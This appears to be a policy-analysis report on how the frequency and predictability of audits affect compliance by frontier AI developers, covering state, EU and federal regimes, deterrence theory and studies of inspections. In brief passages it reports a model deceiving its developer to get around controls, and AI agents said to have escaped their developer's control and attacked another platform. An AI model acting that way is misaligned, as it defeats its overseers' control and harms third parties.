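# How the frequency and predictability of audits affect compliance by frontier AI developers

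## What frontier AI developers are audited on, and how often

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Since 2023, many of them have published safety frameworks, which are policies for measuring and limiting severe risks from their models, such as help with building biological weapons. Legislators have then turned parts of those policies into legal duties. A few legislators have also called for audits, in which someone other than the company checks whether it does what it has promised.

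Designers of an audit system must decide how often to audit a company and how much it should know beforehand. Frequent audits cost more but leave less time for problems to go unnoticed. Announcing the date lets both sides prepare, but it also lets the company improve its practices just for the audit. Researchers have studied these effects for decades in pollution control, workplace safety, taxation and health care. There is little evidence from AI developers yet, because the first American law to require audits of them doesn't impose that requirement until 2028.

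### Audits, evaluations and inspections

An audit is an independent check, using information that is not public, of whether a developer's systems, practices and claims meet stated rules. An evaluation is a narrower test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in software. Developers routinely evaluate their own models. An audit can include evaluations, but it can also rely entirely on documents and interviews. In an inspection, a regulator, or someone acting for it, visits or checks a company to see whether it is following the rules. The regulator chooses when to inspect, whereas a company that hires its own auditor negotiates the date.

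Audit frequency is the average number of audits of one developer in a given period. Predictability is how well the developer can foresee an audit's date, scope or method, and it may know one of these without knowing the others. A developer that knows the date may not know the scope, such as whether the auditor will examine the security of its model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) or its decision to release its latest model. If it knows that the auditor will test whether the model helps with cyberattacks, it may not know the method, such as which prompts the auditor will use, so the test can be hard to rehearse for even when its date is fixed.

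Some audits are triggered by an event, such as a model release or a serious incident, instead of following a fixed schedule. Developers choose their own release dates, so they can predict the timing of a release-triggered audit better than the public can.

### State laws in the United States

California legislated first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. It must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases each new model, including summaries of its risk assessments and of the extent of outside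 evaluators' involvement. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, which includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

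These are all reporting requirements. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require audits or set up inspections. Earlier California proposals did include third-party audits, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government to verify their claims. Verification is currently the weaker part, because officials receive documents and the attorney general can sue over false statements, but nobody is responsible for inspecting the companies. The Carnegie report concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

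New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the same pattern. It shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours, and companies need the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to send their internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). That office may write rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements. As introduced, the bill would have required large developers to retain third-party auditors, but legislators removed that provision, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New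 York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) stresses that the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), but the duties to publish a framework and to undergo audits both start a year later.

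The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to "annually retain a third party" to audit it, beginning on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the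 state.

Those provisions let the developer control the date of the audit. It chooses the auditor and signs the contract, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing the work. The Act also does not define "annually". If it means once per calendar year, a company could hire one auditor in January 2028 and the next in December 2029, almost two years apart, and still technically comply.

The scope of the audit is also predictable. It covers compliance with only one section of the Act, which deals with frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The duty to report incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section, so the auditor need not check it, although the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. The company also sets much of the standard itself, because the audit mainly checks whether it followed the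 framework it wrote, so a developer that commits to less has fewer commitments to break.

The Act is less specific about audit methods. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. But each report must describe the methodology and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so after one audit the company will have a fair idea of what to expect in the next. Companies also have nearly eighteen months between the signing and the first possible audit, and the law firm Cooley already advises developers to build "audit-ready governance structures" well before then.

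None of the three state laws provides for unannounced checks. The closest equivalent is the whistleblower protection in the California and Illinois Acts, which allows employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents to report violations to the authorities without retaliation. Developers cannot control the timing of these reports. Members of the public can also report incidents in all three states, though they seldom know what happens inside a company.

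### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows investigations of general-purpose AI models, the category that includes frontier language models, but does not require yearly audits. Under Article 92, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this when the documents a company has supplied are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Its request for access must give reasons and set a deadline for the company to respond. The company therefore cannot predict when a request will come, but it gets notice before anyone has access to the model.

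Article 75 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, indirectly allows unannounced visits. Where one company builds both a model and a system that runs on it, such as a chatbot, the article gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over that system. Those powers come from a 2019 regulation on product checks and include unannounced on-site inspections. They cover whether the system meets its own obligations under the Act, not whether the developer has properly assessed the risks of the underlying model. Still, the Act is the only law compared here that gives inspectors a legal basis to arrive without warning.

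Developers can show that they meet their duties under the Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in 2025. Signatories agree to run lighter tests at trigger points during a model's life, which they can define by elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or other measures. For the fuller assessment, they agree to bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search and find nobody qualified. The second exception matters because qualified auditors are scarce. Signatories also write their own risk reports for the AI Office, and they agree to update them at least every six months for their most capable models. This is the shortest fixed interval for a risk report on a model in any of these regimes.

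The EU's maximum penalties are far larger than Illinois's. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $100 billion in turnover could be fined up to $3 billion in the EU, but at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois and $3 million for a later one. Even for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

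### The White House accord and bills in Congress

At the federal level, American developers have promised to undergo external audits but have no legal duty to do so. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (listed as SpaceX in later White House statements) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives reports on the other three layers. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should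 police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) uses the same phrase to summarize the terms.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company agreed to set up an in-house team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, both "to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The companies will therefore have hired auditors before they have to settle the standards that the auditors are to check. The December deadline covers only hiring, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor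 model safety’* that there is no date by which the auditors must finish. The published commitments also don't call for a second audit.

Government testing before release is also voluntary. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a blog post (Goryachev, 2026), describes an August 2026 arrangement under which companies may submit advanced models to the government for evaluation up to 30 days before release. The developer sets the date of the evaluation.

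Bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed that requirement in September 2026, the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, describes two rival proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before each release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Because the evaluators would be there permanently, audit frequency would largely stop mattering, though developers would still want to know what the evaluators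 planned to examine.

An Illinois developer might one day be able to comply with a federal regime instead of the Illinois Act. The Act lets state officials accept this substitute only if the federal regime also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. States are also preparing for auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, lists two California measures, SB 813 on auditing standards and AB 1405 on a state register of AI auditors, and a Virginia study of licensing.

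The table compares the regimes that governments or companies have already adopted.

| Regime | Who checks | Interval or trigger | Notice | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No auditor; a state office receives reports | Framework review yearly; internal-use summaries every 3 months; incident reports within 15 days | No visits or audits | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No auditor; a state office receives reports | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | No visits or audits | $1 million, then $3 million |
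| Illinois SB 315 (audits from January 2028) | Independent auditor hired by the developer | Yearly, with no completion date | Developer arranges the date | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | AI Office or experts it appoints | Insufficient information or suspected systemic risk | Request with reasons and a time limit | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
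| EU code of practice | Developer and external evaluators | Trigger points set by the developer; report updates at least every 6 months for top models | Developer arranges the date | None of its own |
| White House accord | External auditor hired by the company | Hiring by 31 December 2026; no interval | Company arranges the date | None |

### Timing rules in developers' own frameworks

Between outside checks, most tests are ones that developers have committed to run themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve published frameworks. Nine have rules on when or how often to evaluate models, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. The frameworks from Cohere, Nvidia and xAI do not.

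Developers' policies differ in what triggers an evaluation. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the one in METR's comparison, called for a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. (Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more hardware.) The Korean company Naver planned to evaluate its models every quarter, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, planned to begin a full programme of tests for dangerous abilities once its models passed 50 percent on a public programming benchmark.

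A compute or capability trigger suits a technology that advances unevenly, because tests come more often when models improve faster. But only the company knows how much effective compute a training run has used, so an outsider who hears nothing for eight months cannot tell whether the company is still below the threshold or has passed it without saying so. A calendar rule is cruder, but anyone can see when a company misses a date. Anthropic moved partly toward a calendar rule in February 2026, when it adopted a third version of its policy with public risk reports every three to six months.

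These rules cover evaluations, so a developer that tests its models every quarter may still go years without an audit. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include some form of accountability, but METR describes these as intentions to set up internal and external oversight. Large developers can also change their frameworks, though California, New York and Illinois each require them to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

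### How well developers keep voluntary commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of the question. It scored 16 companies on their public record, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

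Those figures measure what companies disclosed, which could differ widely from what they do. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose how scores zero, the same as a company that does nothing. A polished document, meanwhile, earns points whether or not the staff follow it. Researchers working from websites cannot tell these cases apart, but an auditor with access to internal records could.

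Promises to publish are easier to check. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025, so eight of the twenty had not yet produced one that it recognised. The California and New York legislatures both found in their Acts that voluntary disclosure by developers was inconsistent and insufficient, and gave this as a reason to make disclosure compulsory.

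One of the best-known disputes was about timing. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish the model card, which summarises a model's testing, until some weeks later. Time reported that August that sixty British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The dispute was partly about whether a release labelled experimental counted as a release at all. SB 53 now requires the transparency report to be published by the time a model is deployed, and it defines deployment as making the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

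## How the chance of being caught deters violations

A developer that skips a required test or publishes a report late may save time and money. According to the economic theory of deterrence, the developer weighs that gain against the penalty it can expect for breaking the rule. Under this theory, more frequent audits should improve compliance because they raise the chance of catching a violation.

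### The basic model

In the 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Becker (1974) assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Their choice depends on the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. Becker expressed every punishment in money, so a prison sentence counts as the lost earnings plus the value the prisoner places on lost freedom. The same method works for a company's punishments, such as losing customers or having to withdraw a product.

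An auditor may visit a company and miss a violation, so the chance of an audit and the chance of detection need separate terms. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, separate them in a mathematical model of an inspector and a possible violator. In a simple version for audits, a company complies when

p × d × F ≥ g

Here p is the chance of an audit, d is the detection probability (the chance that an audit finds a violation that exists), F is the sanction and g is the gain from the violation. The left-hand side is the expected sanction. This version assumes that the company cares only about the average outcome, that every violation an auditor finds leads to the sanction, and that the company keeps its gain even when it is sanctioned.

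Halving the number of audits and doubling the fine leaves the expected sanction unchanged. Becker pointed out that a government could therefore save money by catching few offenders and punishing them heavily, as long as offenders are indifferent to risk. Judges tended to believe that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, which in Becker's model is true only of offenders who like taking risks. State legislators have capped the fines for frontier AI developers, so governments mostly can't make up for fewer audits with larger fines.

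Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the model to income tax in 1972. A taxpayer chooses how much income to hide, knowing that the tax authority will charge a penalty rate on any hidden income it discovers. *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo's later review of this work, shows that the taxpayer will hide some income whenever the tax rate is higher than the penalty rate multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose the tax rate is 30 percent and the penalty rate is 60 percent. Hiding $1,000 saves $300 in tax but costs $600 if the authority finds out, so it pays on average only if the chance of detection is below one half.

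Tax authorities audit far fewer than one in ten taxpayers, so the model seems to predict that nearly everyone cheats, which its critics consider unrealistic. Winston Harrington noticed something similar in pollution control, where firms comply more than their expected fines can explain. Sandmo's answer is partly that employers report wages directly to the tax authority, which makes hiding them pointless however rare audits are. Shame at being found out or a guilty conscience can also keep people honest when cheating would be profitable. Nobody outside a frontier AI developer routinely reports on its internal tests as employers report wages, so its regulator has to rely more on audits and whistleblowers.

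### An example with New York's fines

New York's $1 million maximum fine for a first violation can serve as the value of F. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), the attorney general can seek a fine when a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own safety framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation.

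Suppose an audit is certain (p = 1) and has an even chance of finding the violation (d = 0.5). The expected sanction is then at most $0.5 million, so the fine deters only violations worth less than that. If a developer could gain $50 million by releasing a model before finishing a test that its framework requires, deterring it would take a $100 million sanction. The values of d and g are illustrative, because nobody has measured either for frontier developers. Setting p = 1 overstates the chance of an audit in New York, which doesn't require audits, but it suits Illinois, where the maximum fines are the same.

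The result depends on whether a company that is caught keeps its gain. In the model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, a violator who is caught loses the gain and pays the fine. With the same numbers, a $1 million fine would then deter gains of up to $1 million, and a $50 million fine would deter a $50 million gain. But a regulator can't easily take back the benefit of an early release, such as customers who signed up before a rival's model came out.

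The maximum fine also depends on how violations are counted. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the penalty section doesn't explain how to count them. If a court treated one episode as 34 separate violations, the maximum would reach $100 million. If it treated the episode as a single failure to follow the framework, the maximum would stay at $1 million. That is less than a thousandth of one percent of the $131 billion Anthropic had on hand when it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

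Even these figures may overstate the expected sanction. Sandmo notes that the tax model assumes discovery always leads to conviction, but a court may disagree with the tax authority. In Illinois, the attorney general would have to decide to sue over an auditor's findings and then persuade a court. If half of the violations that auditors find lead to the maximum fine and the rest to no fine, the expected sanction in the example falls to $0.25 million.

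### What repeated audits add

A violation that continues for a long time can be found by a later audit if the first one misses it. The chance that one audit misses it is 1 − d. If the audits are independent, meaning that one auditor's failure to find the violation makes the next auditor no less likely to find it, the chance that all n audits miss it is (1 − d)ⁿ. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore

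1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

With d = 0.5, this chance is 75 percent after two audits and about 94 percent after four.

Real audits are rarely independent. An auditor who reads the same set of documents every year will keep missing a violation that nobody wrote down. If an audit method always finds one half of all violations and never finds the other, its average detection probability is 50 percent, and repeating it does not raise that figure. Suppose instead that each audit has an 80 percent chance of finding each violation in the easier half and a 20 percent chance of finding each one in the harder half. One audit still finds 50 percent of violations on average, but four audits find only 79 percent, because most of the violations left after the first audit are from the harder half.

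| Number of audits | Independent audits | Half easy to find, half hard | Half always found, half never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 66% | 50% |
| 3 | 88% | 74% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 79% | 50% |

A repeat audit can add more to the chance of catching a violation if it uses a different method. An auditor who has already read the documents might next interview engineers or compare the company's testing records with its computer logs. Hiring a different firm helps less if that firm uses the same checklist.

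Repeated audits raise the expected sanction, but never above the sanction itself. If each audit independently has a 50% chance of catching a violation, moving from one audit to four reduces the fine needed to deter a $50 million gain from $100 million to about $53 million. With a single $1 million fine, though, no number of audits will deter a gain of more than $1 million. Moving from one audit to four raises the largest gain that fine can deter from $0.5 million to $0.94 million, whereas raising the fine to $10 million would increase it tenfold.

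More frequent audits also give a company less time to profit from a violation. Suppose a company earns $50 million from a violation, spread evenly over a year, and has to stop once an auditor finds it. With a single audit at the end of the year, the company earns the full $50 million. With an independent audit at the end of each quarter, it earns about $23 million on average. A $1 million fine would still leave the violation profitable, but society would be exposed to it for less time. But quarterly audits would do little about a violation that takes only a day, such as a premature release.

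### General and specific deterrence

Audits can improve compliance even among companies that were not inspected, because they might be. This is called general deterrence. Specific deterrence is better compliance by a company after it has itself been inspected or punished. Shimshack and Ward (2005), who study fines for environmental violations, link general deterrence to the regulator's reputation. A fine on one plant can persuade other plants that the regulator is serious about enforcement.

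In a system like Illinois's, every large developer has an audit each year, so the chance of an audit can hardly rise. General deterrence would have to come from developers learning how much the auditors find and how the state responds. There are few large developers, so each will notice what happens to the others, including if the first serious violation goes unpunished.

The fines partly provide specific deterrence because the maximum is higher for later violations. If an audit is certain to happen and the detection probability is 50 percent, the higher maximum raises the expected sanction from $0.5 million to $1.5 million. Managers may also raise their estimate of the detection probability if the auditor finds a problem they thought was well hidden, or lower it and comply less if the auditor misses the problem.

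### Sanctions other than fines

Becker's F includes everything the company loses, and for a frontier developer the fine may be the smallest part. A blocked release could cost far more. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, and the company disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying (Faegre Drinker, *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration*, 2026). About a fortnight after the order, the government let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). It had lifted the controls by 1 July (Zafar, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, 2026).

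Even a developer that just meets the state laws' $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so one day's lost sales would exceed New York's maximum fine for a first violation. Nineteen days of lost sales would total about $26 million. Most developers have several products, so blocking one model would cost them only part of their sales.

A large sanction deters violations only if violators are more likely to receive it than companies that comply. Suppose a $100 million sanction hits half of violators and a fifth of companies that comply. Violators then expect to lose $50 million and compliant companies $20 million, so complying reduces the expected loss by only $30 million. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but disputed that this justified the order. Zafar's headline describes the controls as never explained.

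Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's share prospectus lists its dispute with the Pentagon among the risks to its business. That dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's models, so the prospect of losing government work over such a dispute gives a developer little reason to follow its safety framework. A government could link contracts more closely to compliance by making them conditional on a clean audit.

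Liability depends on harm. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks money and changes to the company's conduct, and a court order to change how it tests models could cost more than a fine. A developer that skips a test without causing harm will probably never face such a suit. A catastrophe, on the other hand, could cause more damage than a company can pay for, so liability would cover only part of the harm.

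The suit also illustrates how hard it can be to get evidence after an incident. The attorney general accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with a little public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If a company can withhold evidence, a violation may be discovered but go unpunished. An auditor with a right to see internal records reduces that risk.

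The size of the reputational penalty depends on who was harmed. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005) found that polluting companies lost market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties. The study covered 478 cases from 1980 to 2000, and the first press reports of an allegation cut share values by 1.69 percent on average, according to a summary of the same title by the investment firm Mirova. Brady, Evans and Wehrly's *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (2019) repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. For companies that misstated their accounts, however, Karpoff, Lee and Martin's *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008) puts the loss of reputation at over 7.5 times the legal penalty.

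The difference is probably because false accounts hurt investors, who can sell their shares or demand better terms, while pollution mostly hurts people who don't do business with the company. Many of the risks in AI safety frameworks are like pollution in this way. The victims of a biological attack may not be customers of the company whose model helped the attacker. Customers would have more reason to leave a developer that lied about the security of their own data.

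### Misjudged odds, mistakes and vague rules

A company responds to how likely it thinks it is to be caught. Sandmo cites evidence that taxpayers may greatly overestimate their chance of detection, which would help explain why so many pay their taxes. A frontier developer with lawyers and a signed audit contract is unlikely to misjudge the chance of an audit, but it could easily misjudge d, the chance that an audit detects a violation, because auditors have little track record in this field. At first, an unfamiliar auditor may deter violations more than its skill justifies, and the effect could fade as the company learns what the auditor misses.

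Other violations involve no decision to break a rule. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A company can't weigh the gain from an event it doesn't know about, but it decides how much to spend on preventing and detecting such events.

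Suppose better monitoring costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a violation from 30 to 10 percent. If the company is sure to be audited, the audit has a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, and the fine is $1 million, the monitoring saves only $100,000 in expected fines. The fine would have to be $50 million for these savings to cover the cost of the monitoring. An audit can still help without a fine, because a company may fix a problem it didn't know about once the auditor points it out. Deterrence theory leaves out this benefit, which may be larger than the deterrent effect where most violations are mistakes.

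Vague rules make it harder to prove a violation even when the facts are known. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity, but it argued that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI also said that it had no definitive test for such independence and relied on substitute measures.

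An auditor with full access could have checked which safeguards were in place and how the company tested the model, but it would still have had to decide what the framework meant. A second audit wouldn't necessarily help, because the next auditor would have to interpret the same sentence and might accept the same explanation. Clearer wording would make every later audit more likely to detect violations, but a developer has little reason to write commitments precise enough to make its own violations easier to prove.

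## What more frequent inspections achieve

Deterrence theory predicts that companies comply better when audits are more frequent. This is hard to test because inspectors tend to go where something has gone wrong. A factory that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next year whether or not anyone visits, so a simple before-and-after comparison exaggerates the benefit of a visit. A comparison between factories can understate the benefit, because dangerous factories attract more inspectors. The best studies avoid both problems by using inspections that a regulator or researcher assigned at random.

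A study of inspections may mix three effects: specific deterrence (of the inspected company), general deterrence (of other companies), and correction, in which the inspector finds a violation and makes the company fix it.

### Changes at the inspected workplace

California's workplace safety agency picked some of its inspection sites at random from high-hazard industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. Levine, Toffel and Johnson found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings. With about 400 workplaces on each side, neither estimate is precise,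 and a few severe injuries can change the cost figure a lot.

The study counted injuries rather than violations, so its result doesn't depend on what inspectors noticed. Firms might have responded by hiding minor injuries, but that would hardly have reduced total costs, which also fell. Both groups were in California and faced the same regulator, so the comparison would miss any general deterrence, where the threat of a visit makes every workplace safer. The 9 percent reduction therefore combines specific deterrence with correction, such as fitting a guard to a machine, which prevents injuries for years even if no one becomes more cautious. The study can't easily separate the two.

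Later American studies disagree about how long the benefit lasts. Johnson, Levine and Toffel, in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), used random assignment in a federal programme and again found about 9 percent fewer serious injuries, over five years. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (2019), by Ling Li and Perry Singleton, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury-rate cutoff for a federal inspection list. Injuries that kept people off work or changed their duties became less common in the year after the inspections, but there was no effect in later years or on other injuries. The effect was clearer in manufacturing than in health services.

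How often to audit depends heavily on this disagreement about how long an inspection's effect lasts. Yearly inspections largely repeat work already done if one inspection improves conduct for five years, but they are close to the minimum needed if the improvement is gone after a year. For frontier AI developers, the improvement probably lasts closer to one year than five, because they often replace their models and rewrite their test procedures, and a fix to last year's procedure may not carry over to this year's.

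Catching a company's violations doesn't reliably improve its later conduct. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) found that citing American nursing homes for poor care had mixed effects on the care they gave later.

*Randomized Regulation*, by Bedoya, Das and Dolinger, reports a larger experiment in Kenya with a clearer result. The experiment covered all 1,348 health facilities in three counties, grouped into 273 markets that were randomly assigned to a new inspection regime or the old one. Inspectors could recommend closing a facility or give it a timeline for improvements. Compliance with patient safety measures rose, more so in private facilities than in public ones. But the reform changed the content and consequences of inspections as well as their frequency, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of frequency. The effect of audits in Illinois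 will be similarly hard to isolate after 2028, because the state's law introduces audits, published summaries and fines almost together.

### Changes before an inspector arrives

Some of the best evidence that the prospect of an audit changes conduct comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), an experiment with more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. In the comparison villages, the chance of a government audit was 4 percent. Officials in the other villages learned before construction began that an audit was certain. Independent engineers then estimated what each finished road should have cost, and Olken compared their estimates with what the village said it had spent.

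When audits were certain to happen, missing money fell by eight percentage points, from a little over a quarter of spending to about a fifth. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice as large. Giving villagers a bigger part in monitoring had little effect on average. Because officials knew about the audit before they spent the money, most of the improvement must have come from their being more careful beforehand rather than from corrections afterwards.

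About a fifth of the money still disappeared in villages where officials were sure of an audit. The chance of an audit could go no higher, so the basic deterrence model implies that the probability of detection or the sanction was too low. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, such as poor paperwork, which are seldom enough to convict anyone of theft. Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which an audit of the accounts was less likely to catch. Like these officials, large developers in Illinois will know that an audit is coming and roughly what it will cover.

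In Norway, by contrast, announcing more frequent audits had no measurable effect on firms' compliance, but an actual audit raised later compliance substantially. These findings come from a small randomised experiment by the country's environmental agency, analysed in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2013).

Differences between the two experiments may partly explain their conflicting results. Indonesian officials went from a very unlikely audit to a certain one before they had made any of the project's spending decisions. The Norwegian firms were already running their plants. Some may not have known that they were breaking a rule until an auditor told them, and announcing an audit can't deter a violation that a firm doesn't know about. The Norwegian experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. Still, its result is a reason to doubt that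 an audit requirement will change developers' behavior much before an auditor arrives.

Telle also compared on-site audits with self-audits, in which firms check themselves and report what they find. The on-site audits detected more violations. An earlier version of the paper, Telle (2012), describes this as "evasive reporting", while the published version uses the milder "under-reporting". Firms may have concealed violations or just missed things that an outsider would notice. In either case, frequent self-reports, which California and New York rely on heavily, are a poor replacement for audits.

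A fine can prevent more violations at other companies combined than at the company that was fined. Shimshack and Ward studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other plants was almost as strong as on the fined plant. In a state with 20 similar plants, more than nine-tenths of the reduction in violations would therefore come from plants that weren't fined.

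This evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment because regulators choose when to fine and may become stricter in other ways at the same time. But it shows how much a comparison like the Californian one can leave out. It also concerns fines, and an inspection that never leads to one may not have this effect.

### What happens when inspections are late

Researchers can also study frequency by looking at what happens when inspections lapse. American nursing homes are supposed to have a standard inspection at least every 15 months, but many state agencies halted or cut back their visits during the COVID-19 pandemic. Wilson Lin, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu and Susan Feng Lu studied how these delays affected quality in a 2025 working paper, *Do Inspection Delays Lead to Quality Decline?* According to a summary in the *Senior Care Policy Brief* (2025) from the Long Term Care Community Coalition, which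 campaigns for nursing home residents, longer gaps went with higher rates of health violations. Any delay beyond 15 months led to a measurable decline in quality, which was especially large once the gap passed 24 months.

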